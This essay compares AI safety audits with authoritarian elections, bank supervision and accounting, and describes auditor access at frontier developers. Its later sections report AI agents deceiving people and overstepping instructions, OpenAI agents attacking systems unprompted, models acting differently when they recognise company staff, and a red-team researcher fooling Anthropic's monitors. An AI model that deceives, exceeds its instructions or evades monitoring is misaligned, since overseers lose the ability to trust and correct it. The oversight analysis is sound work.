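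Pop-Eleches and Robertson explain how an election can lead to either a political opening or a crackdown. People in authoritarian countries know little about how strong their government is. An election tests that strength in public at each stage, from registering candidates and campaigning to counting the votes and getting courts and officials to confirm the result. A surprise at any stage can persuade judges, police or politicians to change sides, or frighten hardliners into a crackdown. They tested this on political changes around the world from 1992 to 2008 and found that openings and crackdowns often had very similar causes.

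They expected flawed elections to have larger effects than completely fair ones, because people in freer countries already know most of what they would learn from an election. If this applies to audits, a finding about a secretive developer should have more effect than the same finding about an open one, provided the secretive developer lets auditors find and publish anything at all. The secretive developer should also be more likely to react by narrowing the next audit.

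### Hungary in 2026, and some incumbents who survived

In 2020, Levitsky and Way called Hungary the clearest case of a newer kind of competitive authoritarianism, in which an elected government dismantles an established democracy by subtle means. Fidesz packed the Constitutional Court and the election commission, and by late 2018 its allies controlled more than 500 media outlets. It redrew constituencies in its favour, abolished run-off votes and banned campaign advertising on private media. In 2014 it kept its two-thirds majority with only 45 per cent of the vote. Orbán's hold on power appeared secure to Levitsky and Way because the competition was unfair and the opposition was weak and divided.

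The opposition did not stay divided. According to *Elections in Hungary* (2026), by the Warsaw research institute OSW, Tisza had 53 per cent of the vote in the April 2026 election and Fidesz and its ally had 38 per cent, with 98.9 per cent of votes counted. Tisza won a much larger share of the seats than of the votes, enough to change the constitution. OSW attributes the size of the majority to an electoral system that rewards the winning party. Fidesz had redesigned much of that system and benefited from it for years, so its own rules probably made its defeat worse.

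The reasons voters turned against Orbán are less clear. PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) reports a record preliminary turnout of 79.5 per cent and notes that Tisza had never contested a parliamentary election before. Central European Times' *Hungary's political earthquake* (2026) describes a stagnant economy and a party that had barely existed two years earlier. The vote partly fits the research on coalitions, since Orbán's opponents gathered behind a single party, but they backed a newcomer instead of negotiating an alliance. It also fits the older finding about linkage, because Hungary is an EU member with dense Western ties. But Orbán had governed for 16 years despite those ties, so they can't be the whole explanation.

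Other incumbents have survived. Levitsky and Way write that Hun Sen, Cambodia's ruler, allowed competitive elections under intense foreign pressure in the 1990s, then banned the main opposition party once that pressure eased and China offered support. In Honduras, President Juan Orlando Hernández won re-election in a vote marred by irregularities. Despite massive protests and a call for a recount from the Organization of American States, the Trump administration stayed silent and the Honduran elite felt little need to break with him. Daniel Ortega's government in Nicaragua crushed protests in 2018, killing hundreds of people.

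An unfair contest can threaten an incumbent for a long time without removing it. Sixteen years is a long wait for a country, and would be much too long for anyone relying on audits to catch a dangerous model before its release.

### What it would mean for a developer to lose

The obvious objection is that an auditor cannot win office, so the incumbent faces no threat of removal and its dilemma disappears. One reply is that a developer can lose other things it values. If a release is delayed, the developer loses revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors. A forced change in how it trains or monitors models may do less harm at first but affect every later model. Losing a licence would be closest to losing office, although this can happen only if the law requires the developer to have one.

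Incumbents also suffer partial defeats in elections. Pop-Eleches and Robertson cite Mexico's 1988 election as one that exposed the government's weakness and led it to make concessions to the opposition. The ruling party stayed in office until 2000. Audits seem much more likely to produce such concessions than anything like Milošević's fall.

The reply holds only if the developer really loses something and the audit helped cause the loss. A developer may postpone a model for commercial reasons and credit its auditors, or drop a practice it already planned to end. A convincing case would be one in which a developer resisted a change that hurt its interests, then made it soon after an audit finding.

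### What this view predicts

If this view is right, audits should make public some findings that the developer would have preferred to keep quiet. Mild criticism would also fit the sceptical view, so the two views differ over serious findings, such as evidence that a released model is more dangerous than its developer said. The hopeful view would be much stronger if auditors published such evidence several times over the next few years on terms the developer set, and weaker if it came out only through leaks and lawsuits.

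The effect of a finding should also depend on who is pressing the developer. Of two companies that receive similar criticism, the one with anxious customers, outspoken staff or a watchful regulator should change more. If companies respond about the same regardless of pressure, linkage and leverage are poor predictors of an audit's effect.

Improvements should come rapidly after scandals, with long quiet periods in between. An accident or an exposed cover-up would bring the developer's critics together and make them harder to refuse. The research on near-victories suggests that some scandals will have the opposite effect, and that a developer that survives one without losing customers or staff may give the next auditor less access than the last.

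## The view that the overseen party wants the truth but keeps it private

A developer can have good reasons to want an auditor to find faults in its models. Attackers will look for the same faults, rivals and regulators may come across them, and the developer would rather know first. It may also prefer that nobody else finds out. Auditors would then report frankly to the developer, but little would be made public. Some political scientists similarly argue that dictators tolerate elections, legislatures and newspapers because these reveal things that nobody would dare to tell the dictators directly.

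### Why rulers hear too little bad news

People who fear a ruler avoid saying anything that might displease him, so he can't tell real support from pretence. The economist Ronald Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, illustrated this with the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he had done. Greek cities that held musical contests began sending him every available prize, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened.

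Power makes the problem worse, because the more a ruler frightens people, the less he knows about what they think. In late 1989 Nicolae Ceauşescu, Romania's communist leader, condemned unrest in another city from a balcony in Bucharest. He evidently expected the crowd, which party officials had gathered, to cheer, but it jeered, and he was dead within four days.

*Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tells the Ceauşescu story and presents a mathematical model of the choice such a ruler faces. He can call out the security forces, which is costly and may be unnecessary, or trust the applause and risk being overthrown. In a very repressive state, nobody believes the applause and the security forces are cheap to use, so he calls them out. In a moderately repressive state, he may trust the applause, and he is sometimes overthrown as a result.

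The head of an AI company doesn't frighten employees in this way but does control their pay and promotion. An engineer who reports a serious fault a week before a release may delay the work of a hundred colleagues, and each manager who passes the report upward has some reason to understate the fault. The version that reaches the head of the company may therefore be very unreliable.

### Elections, legislatures and newspapers as sources

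Communist dictatorships relied on secret police and informants to find out what people thought, while Mexico's ruling party, the PRI, could use election results. Beatriz Magaloni's *Voting for Autocracy* argues that the party learned from these results how much support it had and where. It then steered government money to its supporters and withheld it from places that had defected. The party also used elections to judge its own politicians, rewarding those who got voters to the polls and kept their districts quiet. A poor result could therefore reveal a weak local boss as well as unhappy voters.

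Legislatures can help a ruler through co-optation, which means bringing possible opponents into the regime and giving them a reason to cooperate. Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski studied all the authoritarian rulers in power between 1946 and 1996 for *Authoritarian Institutions and the Survival of Autocrats* (2007). They found evidence that legislatures with parties in them lengthen a ruler's time in office, because opponents who hold seats gain a stake in his survival. As with elections, though, rulers who are already secure may be more willing to allow a legislature. The ruler also learns what opponents want by bargaining with them in meetings, before they protest in public.

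Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin argued in 2009 that a ruler may allow some press freedom because newspapers can expose bad officials. They argued that rulers of countries rich in natural resources are less likely to do so, and tend to suppress the press and control their officials with secret police instead.

*China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen 2014) uses a model to show why a government might allow critical reporting but limit it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a country has 100 towns, each run by an official who may be stealing. Residents know whether their own town is doing badly but not how many others are. If the government let them, journalists would expose every failing town, and the government could punish the officials. But if 60 towns were failing, their residents could learn this by counting the stories, and might realise that enough people shared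 their anger for a revolt to succeed. A complete ban would prevent this, but officials could then steal without fear of the press.

The government may do better by setting a limit of, say, 30 stories. If 20 towns are in trouble, all 20 stories appear and readers can see that the problem is small. If 60 are in trouble, censors halt the reporting at 30, and readers know only that at least 30 towns are in trouble. The limit has to be low enough that reaching it doesn't set off a revolt. Journalists must also stick to local failures, because free reporting on national politics would reveal how widespread the trouble is. In the model, this arrangement becomes more attractive as the government's other means of watching its officials get weaker.

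Lorentzen sees much of this in China. In 2000 the newspaper *Southern Weekend* reported that careless blood collection had infected entire villages in Henan province with HIV, often with the collusion of local officials. Journalists understand that they may report on low-level officials and solvable problems, but not on the party's central role. The Central Propaganda Department often lets them investigate a scandal for a while and then stops the coverage, as it did after the Sichuan earthquake in 2008. Lorentzen doubts that this pattern arises only because reporters are quicker than censors, since the department can dismiss an editor without formal justification, so a loophole would offer little protection.

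### How much rulers learn

If elections inform rulers, a bad result should change what they do. Michael Miller tested this in *Elections, information, and policy responsiveness in autocratic regimes* (2015) by comparing election results with later government spending across many autocracies. After the ruling party had an electoral setback, spending on education and welfare tended to rise and military spending to fall. Miller found no such effect in resource-rich regimes, which roughly fits Egorov, Guriev and Sonin's argument, since a ruler with oil money has less need to know what is going wrong. A summary of Miller's work for the Scholars Strategy Network adds that electoral autocracies respond less to voters than democracies do.

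Village elections in China provide stronger evidence, because the central government introduced them at different times in different villages, apparently without regard to local conditions. In *The Rise and Fall of Local Elections in China*, Martinez-Bravo, Padró i Miquel and colleagues (2022) used this timing to compare changes in villages after their first election with changes in villages that had not yet voted. They collected nearly four decades of records from more than 200 villages. The elections replaced an appointed village chairman with an elected one, while the Communist Party continued to appoint the party secretary.

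Elections gave the government better local officials. Elected chairmen spent more on public goods and leased less village land to businesses. But the government also lost some control over villagers, because elected chairmen granted more exemptions from the One Child Policy and gave up less land to permanent expropriation, which villagers liked.

The Chinese government later took back much of the control it had given villages. From the early 2000s, county governments began to supervise village spending more tightly and visit more often. Martinez-Bravo and colleagues found that elected chairmen lost autonomy fastest where county revenue grew fastest relative to the local economy, and that the loss was smaller in villages far from the county seat. They conclude that autocrats use local elections as a cheap substitute for inspection, and curtail them once they can afford to inspect themselves.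 A developer might similarly cut back outside audits if its own monitoring became good enough.

There is also reason to doubt how much a ruler can learn from election results. The PRI punished towns that elected the opposition, and Diaz-Cayeros, Magaloni and Weingast (2003) argue in *Tragic Brilliance* that this threat led citizens to support the party actively. The punishment made results a worse guide to what people thought, because a vote for the PRI could mean approval or only fear of losing a new road.

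Officials distort the figures too. Rundlett and Svolik (2016) argue in *Deliver the Vote! Micromotives and Macrobehavior in Electoral Fraud* that rulers rarely organise fraud centrally and leave most of it to local operatives, whose interests differ from the rulers'. These operatives tend to follow one another's lead and produce too much fraud or too little. A ruler who wins by a landslide may not know how much of it his own people made up.

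The same could happen inside a company. If executives punished every team where an auditor found a fault, teams would learn to steer auditors away from their weak spots. An executive who wanted accurate findings would have to be more lenient with the people who caused the faults, at least those who reported them.

### Why audits suit this purpose better than newspapers

A newspaper informs both the ruler and the public. In Lorentzen's model, a government that halts the reporting also stops learning which of the remaining officials are failing. An audit contract lets a developer learn what it needs to know without giving its critics the same material, because the auditor can give the developer a full account and publish an edited one. METR did this when Anthropic removed much of the evidence from its assessment of how far AI was speeding up the company's research.

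A developer that wants the truth but keeps it private is quite different from one putting up a façade, although the public might not be able to tell them apart. A developer interested only in appearances would choose an undemanding auditor and easy questions, since it has no use for the answers. One that wanted the answers would look for the most capable auditor it could find, show it a great deal, and bind it to secrecy. It would also spend money on repairs that outsiders would never hear about.

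The public can benefit somewhat even when the overseen party keeps the truth private. Chinese villagers got better public services even though the government had its own reasons for letting them vote. Likewise, if a model can be tricked into handing over customers' data, the developer and its customers both gain when an auditor finds the flaw and the developer fixes it. The company's interests conflict with the public's when a repair costs the company more than the fault does, as it might if the harm would fall mostly on people who are not its customers. They conflict completely if the auditor concludes that the company shouldn't release the model at all. Secrecy matters most in these cases, because nobody outside the company can press it to act.

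The view also assumes that a developer is better off knowing. That is usually true of a software bug, but a written warning about a model may be used in court if the developer releases the model anyway and somebody is hurt. Some executives might therefore prefer to hear findings by telephone, or not to ask at all. This revives the sceptics' argument, since a developer could want the truth about its security but avoid learning about its larger risks.

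### Why not simply ask the staff?

A developer's own employees know its models far better than an outside auditor does, and the developer can give its employees full access without worrying much about leaks. According to this objection, a company that only wanted information would not need auditors, so a company that invites them must be doing so for publicity.

The objection is a good one when the fault is technical and nobody has a reason to hide it, but it is weaker when reporting the fault would hurt the person who found it. Staff may own shares in the company or have friends on the team that built the model. Even a conscientious employee can stop noticing a problem that everyone has lived with for a year. An auditor is less exposed to these pressures, but may be influenced by the hope of being invited back.

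Auditors may also know things a developer's staff don't. A government institute may have specialists in weapons or espionage whom a company would struggle to hire, and a group that has tested several developers' models can recognise a fault it has seen elsewhere. This advantage probably shrinks as developers hire more specialists.

The best reply is that an external audit could settle disputes inside the company. Suppose a safety team has argued for months that a model needs another round of tests, and the product team says the safety team always asks for more. The chief executive may be unable to judge who is right, and each side has an interest in the answer. A report from a respected outsider could resolve the dispute even if it only repeated what the safety team had already said. But an auditor known to agree with whoever hired it couldn't do this.

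That leaves the developer with something like Wintrobe's problem. The more power it has over an auditor, the less it can trust the auditor's good news. A developer that wanted candour would give up some of that power, for example by paying in advance or promising not to end the arrangement over an unwelcome finding. It could do both and still control publication. If it insists on being able to dismiss the auditor at any moment, it either hasn't understood the problem or cares less about the truth than it says.

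Co-optation can subtly weaken an auditor's candour. An embedded evaluator gains knowledge, standing and early access to new models, and would lose all of it by leaving. Like an opposition politician with a seat in a dictator's legislature, the evaluator may press hard on small issues but avoid a public break with the developer over large ones. The developer might be content with this, as long as the evaluator still speaks freely in private.

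### Repairs without admissions

If this view is right, private audit reports should be much fuller than public ones, and the extra material should be largely findings that would embarrass the developer. Outsiders usually can't compare the two, but former employees or court cases may eventually reveal some of the private reports. If those were as bland as the published versions, the sceptics' explanation would fit better.

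On this view, auditors' access should also widen faster than their right to publish. A developer that finds audits useful has reason to show auditors more each year, including internal documents and staff, while its reasons for keeping the results private stay the same or grow stronger as auditors learn more. A developer that offered an unrestricted right to publish before it offered deep access would contradict this prediction. Access could later shrink without any scandal, as village autonomy did in China, once the developer had built monitoring tools that provided the same information.

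If this view is right, developers would quickly repair gaps in security or monitoring, often before the report appears, because the repair protects them and lets them describe the problem as already fixed. But they would resist a conclusion that a model is too dangerous to release, or that an earlier public assurance was wrong, by disputing the auditor's methods or the meaning of a threshold. A company that repaired faults promptly but never accepted such a conclusion would fit this view closely.

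## The view that audits resemble bank supervision and accounting more than elections

Companies let outsiders inspect them long before language models existed. Accountants check their books, examiners visit banks, and laboratories test electrical goods and infant formula. Some people think this history is a better guide to AI audits than research on unfair elections, because a company is not a government. They blame the faults of current audits on missing rules, such as agreed standards and ways to pay auditors without compromising their independence, and note that other industries have already had to write such rules.

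### How a developer differs from a ruler

Unlike a ruling party, which can change an election law it dislikes, a developer is subject to laws that other people write. A government could order it to admit inspectors, decide what they may see, and punish it for misleading them. The incumbents that Levitsky and Way studied faced foreign pressure, but no foreign government could legislate for them. Audits could therefore improve without the developer's consent, which changes the prediction, but only if a government acts. Brundage and colleagues note that existing regulations generally require AI companies to have some kind of safety policy but set few substantive standards for what it must achieve. An auditor who checks a company against its own policy is rather like an observer who judges an election by rules the ruling party wrote.

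Developers also have competitors, and their employees and customers can leave far more easily than most citizens can leave a country. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, though this is his own account of his company's good influence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects that some candidates cite the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals.

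Product testing is better evidence that markets can create demand for inspection. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to certify their goods, and its mark appears on 22 billion products a year. But according to Brundage and colleagues, governments have often had to make testing compulsory to get everyone to take part.

Competition can also discourage audits, since a company that delays a model for a thorough audit may lose ground to one that doesn't. The media scholar Dave Karpf made a related point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a reply to Amodei. He called a race between unencumbered companies for market share and investors' cash a recipe for the worst outcomes, and noted that Anthropic was winning it. Competition therefore affects the strength of the prediction but not its direction. It weakens a developer's control over its auditors if customers reward a good audit,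 and strengthens that control if they reward an early release.

An auditor isn't trying to replace the developer, so a developer has less reason to fear an auditor than a ruler has to fear an opposition leader. Companies already hire penetration testers to break into their computer networks, then work with them to fix the weaknesses they find. Friendship with the developer's staff is a greater danger to audits than repression. In Jacek Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, in *Scientific American*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, describes embedded auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks, and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. In the same article, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Audits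 would therefore tend to fail by becoming gentler over the years, rather than through crackdowns like those that follow a close election.

Finally, AI audits are new. Hungary's government took over institutions that had once worked, but there has never been a better system of AI audits to weaken. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Many of today's limits may exist because this work is unfinished. Aviation safety rules also developed in stages. Industry leaders championed the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed flying could not succeed commercially without federal safety rules, and the rules became much stricter after a collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956.

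Scholars once saw unfair elections as a problem that new democracies would outgrow, but some of the regimes that held them lasted for decades. The newness of safety audits is likewise no reason to expect restrictions on auditors to disappear. It does make a restriction in 2026 weaker evidence of a developer's intentions than the same restriction would be in 2036.

### Supervisors inside banks

The comparison with banks comes from Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay in which he promised to admit embedded evaluators. He wanted AI companies to slow the improvement of their models because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems without being asked to. Amodei gave the evaluators the job of checking that companies keep any promise to slow down.

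Bank supervision is an attractive model for AI audits because someone who works inside a company every day can notice a problem while it is still small, at a stage that a visitor with two weeks' access would probably miss. People also don't generally assume that a bank controls its supervisor just because the supervisor works on site.

A bank does not control its supervisor because the supervisor's authority comes from law, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. SE Gyges, who raised this objection, added that Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. Such a contract would constrain Anthropic much more than a promise, though less than a statute.

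Inspectors with legal power also depend less on the public. A supervisor who can order a bank to change its conduct can be effective even if nobody else reads the report. An evaluator who can't give orders has to persuade somebody, which usually requires publishing. Secrecy that would do little harm in bank supervision could therefore leave an AI evaluator with almost no influence.

Even a bank supervisor's legal powers depend on the government of the day, which can tell supervisors to object less if it thinks they are too strict. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that recent US policies have made it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap those policies.

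Amodei would like legislation to supply some of the missing powers. In November he outlined a law that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He also says, in passages Mowshowitz quotes, that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law, and that a company should not escape liability for harm just by complying with AI legislation. An evaluator under such a law would have much in common with a bank supervisor. Until one passes, METR's position at Anthropic is closer to an invited election observer's, and the bank comparison describes what Amodei hopes it will become.

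### What each level of audit can establish

Accounting is a closer match in one respect, because private firms do the audits and the company being audited usually pays them. Brundage and colleagues draw lessons from accounting and several other industries, including aviation, food safety and penetration testing. They borrow accounting's practice of telling readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Financial auditors distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, and the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) make a similar distinction for AI audits.

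| Level | Typical work | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months testing one system, with some internal documents and interviews | Standard tests found no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with partial access to the workings of key systems, decision records and staff in several departments | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
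| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

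At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model being examined is the one customers use, so it no longer relies mainly on the company's word. AAL-3 adds an account of the company's computing power, so a large secret training run would show up as missing computer time. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant for cases where the parties deeply distrust each other, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

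Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier system and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

These levels partly measure how much control the developer has given up. At AAL-3, the developer can no longer decide which questions are off limits, and someone else must pay the auditor. Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). That is far more access than AAL-1 involves, but access that a company can withdraw probably does not give auditors the authority AAL-3 requires.

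Stating the level could also answer part of the sceptics' case. They fear that readers will mistake a careful report on a minor question for evidence that the company is safe overall, and Brundage and colleagues have a similar worry. An auditor might accurately report that a company's flagship product is well controlled without examining a riskier model that only the company's staff use. A clear label would warn readers about this if they understood it. Accounting gives some reason to doubt that they would, because much of the public still believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, which auditors have never promised.

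### Enron and Boeing

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after reporting false profits in accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. The following year Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to set standards for auditors, inspect their work and punish serious failures. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI.

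The speed of the reform supports the accounting model, since an opposition party in an electoral autocracy cannot expect parliament to fix the election law within a year of a scandal. But the law had already required companies like Enron to have their accounts audited, so requiring audits was not enough by itself.

Brundage and colleagues blame such failures on auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. This doesn't quite fit Enron, because Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had many other clients, but the partners who handled Enron's account still had strong reasons to keep it. A rule that limits how much of an auditor's income may come from one client could miss this kind of dependence. Sarbanes–Oxley quickly changed who oversaw auditors but did less to change auditors' incentives, since conflicts of interest and box-ticking persisted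 after it passed.

Boeing is a harder case for people who trust law, because aviation already had a powerful regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration gradually delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96 per cent of the parts of its 737 MAX. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, but in internal surveys 39 per cent of them perceived undue pressure from management and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and in 2020 Congress limited self-certification.

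The regulator still had its powers, but it had let the company take over much of the checking, which is roughly what the sceptics expect to happen with AI developers and their auditors. Mature industries therefore show that law can create strong oversight, but also that a company can regain control of that oversight with the regulator's consent.

### When there is little to check against

An accountant can check a company's reported profit against its records and agreed rules for calculating profit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that AI auditors have no equivalent for the risk that people lose control of AI. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' scores on behavioural tests, but it is hard to tell whether training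 just taught the models to do well on those tests. The companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

Unlike a set of accounts, an AI model may also behave differently depending on who is examining it. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit research group, reported that frontier models tended to answer more cautiously when they identified the user as an AI company's employee, though the effects were small on average. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning did not, Krywko reports.

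Even an auditor who could examine and publish everything would have to rely heavily on judgement, and two equally good auditors might disagree. Cotra would therefore like outsiders to spend less effort verifying companies' claims and more producing evidence as scientists do, by forming hypotheses about possible dangers and finding inventive ways to test them.

Her argument weakens the comparison with autocracies because it attributes much of the problem to the science rather than to the developer's control. It also weakens the comparisons with banking and accounting, where inspectors have far more to check against.

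However, the developer's control matters more when the science is weak. If a standard test could settle a question, a company would gain little by choosing a friendly auditor, because any competent auditor would get the same result. When the answer depends on judgement, the company can influence it by choosing the auditor and the evidence the auditor sees. Readers who can't see that evidence will struggle to tell a fair assessment from a generous one.

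Cotra makes part of this case herself when she argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can judge the evaluators and notice when companies hire overly friendly ones. Publication would also let rival companies learn from one another, and would involve scientists who would suffer from a disaster but have less to gain from rapid development. None of this can happen if the developer keeps most of the evidence private. Still, removing the developer's control would not produce certainty, and its first effect might well be to make disagreements among experts more visible.

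### Rules before motives

If audits resemble bank supervision and accounting more than elections, their quality should depend more on the rules than on the developer's attitude. Two companies with very different views of safety should receive similar audits under the same law, and a company's audits should improve when the law improves. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI could provide a test. Companies that sign it agree to independent external evaluations, so far as they can find qualified evaluators. Many developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta had not. If this view is right, the signatories' audits should become noticeably better than other companies' audits, even when the same evaluator does both.

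Liability should also matter. An auditor who fears a lawsuit over an honest finding may soften it or avoid the riskiest systems, but one who can't be sued has less reason to be careful. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow established best practices. Audits should be most candid in countries that offer this protection but still punish negligence.

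On this view, who pays an auditor should also affect how critical it is. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. If Accenture's funding starts to come from one of those sources instead, it should become more critical.

People who prefer the accounting model disagree most sharply with the sceptics about what happens after a good law passes. Schedler's work suggests that the developer would tighten its control over other parts of the audit. Supporters of the accounting model expect a real improvement within a year or two, with access and scope holding steady or widening as publication becomes freer. They should be less confident about the following decade, since Boeing's regulator gradually became less able to oversee the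 company even though it kept its legal powers.

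## Who decides what auditors see and examine

Outsiders had more access to frontier developers in 2026 than in earlier years, so the four views can be tested against events. Sceptics expect access to widen only where the developer gives up little. If developers mainly want private information, auditors' access should grow faster than their right to publish. On the hopeful view, companies under outside pressure should change most. On the accounting view, audits should differ more between legal systems than between companies.

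### What each kind of access can reveal

Most outside testers have had only black-box access, through a model's public interface. Some auditors also get a version without safeguards, which are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Others can read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. An audit could also extend beyond the model to the company's documents, staff and training records.

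| Access | What it can reveal | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Harmful behaviour that an ordinary customer could trigger | Abilities that the safeguards conceal; stronger models that only staff use |
| Model with safeguards removed | What the model can do when nothing makes it refuse | Whether the safeguards would stop a real attacker |
| Visible reasoning | Plans or deception that the model writes down | Processing that leaves no written trace |
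| Internal documents | Incidents, test results and doubts that the company kept private | Anything that nobody recorded or handed over |
| Staff interviews | Why people made a decision; where practice departs from the documents | What staff do not know or are afraid to say |
| Training records | What the training rewarded; problems that appeared and vanished before release | Faults that show up only in use |

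An auditor with several kinds of access can check one against another. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but the true figure might plausibly exceed two. The public sentence was defensible but sounded much more certain than the private version, and testing the model would not have exposed the difference.

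### Short tests before release

From 2023 to 2025, outside testers usually examined a model briefly, just before its release. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. It could not fine-tune the model (train it further, which can bring out hidden abilities) and did not have access to the final version. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. That November, it and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The developer chose which version to share and when, and its release date limited the testers' time with the model before the public could use it.

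### Four companies and one question

In February 2026 METR began to examine companies instead of single models. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) covers four weeks from 16 February, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. All four were using AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) for internal work. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, and keep it going if the company tried to stop it.

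Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR also ran its own tests. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these included eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure.

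METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. They could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

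The finding about monitoring depended most on inside access. A METR researcher spent several weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thought the same attack would be very difficult for current models, which do their hard thinking in writing.

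METR still had to take some things on trust. Its confidence in monitoring rested partly on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. An auditor with access to training records might have been able to check these statements.

METR's assessment covered one kind of danger, misalignment among agents working inside the four companies. It did not try to judge, for example, whether customers could use the models to build weapons or whether the companies should release them. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a reader could not easily tell which had the weakest monitoring.

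The companies did not dictate the scope of the exercise, but METR designed it partly to keep them willing to take part. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. The published list of participants therefore shows only who stayed to the end, and outsiders cannot know whether other companies started and withdrew. This problem is rare in election observation, because the public usually finds out when a government turns observers away.

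### Desks at Anthropic

The access that Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 goes further. Anthropic said it wanted public accountability for its decisions but could not publish all the relevant information, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It would instead show that information to evaluators, who would publish reasoned conclusions.

According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, workspace and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. They can watch models during training and see how the safeguards operate. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions.

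Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest, Anthropic decides what the evaluator needs for a narrow study and must approve publication. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, where it has access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require some redactions.

Even METR cannot see some information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the internal design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic says it withholds the design because evaluators also work for its competitors and might leak a secret by accident, and because the design usually has little bearing on risk. The worry about leaks is reasonable. METR (2026) disclosed in *Update on Security at METR* that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems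 in May. It believed they had reached nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses.

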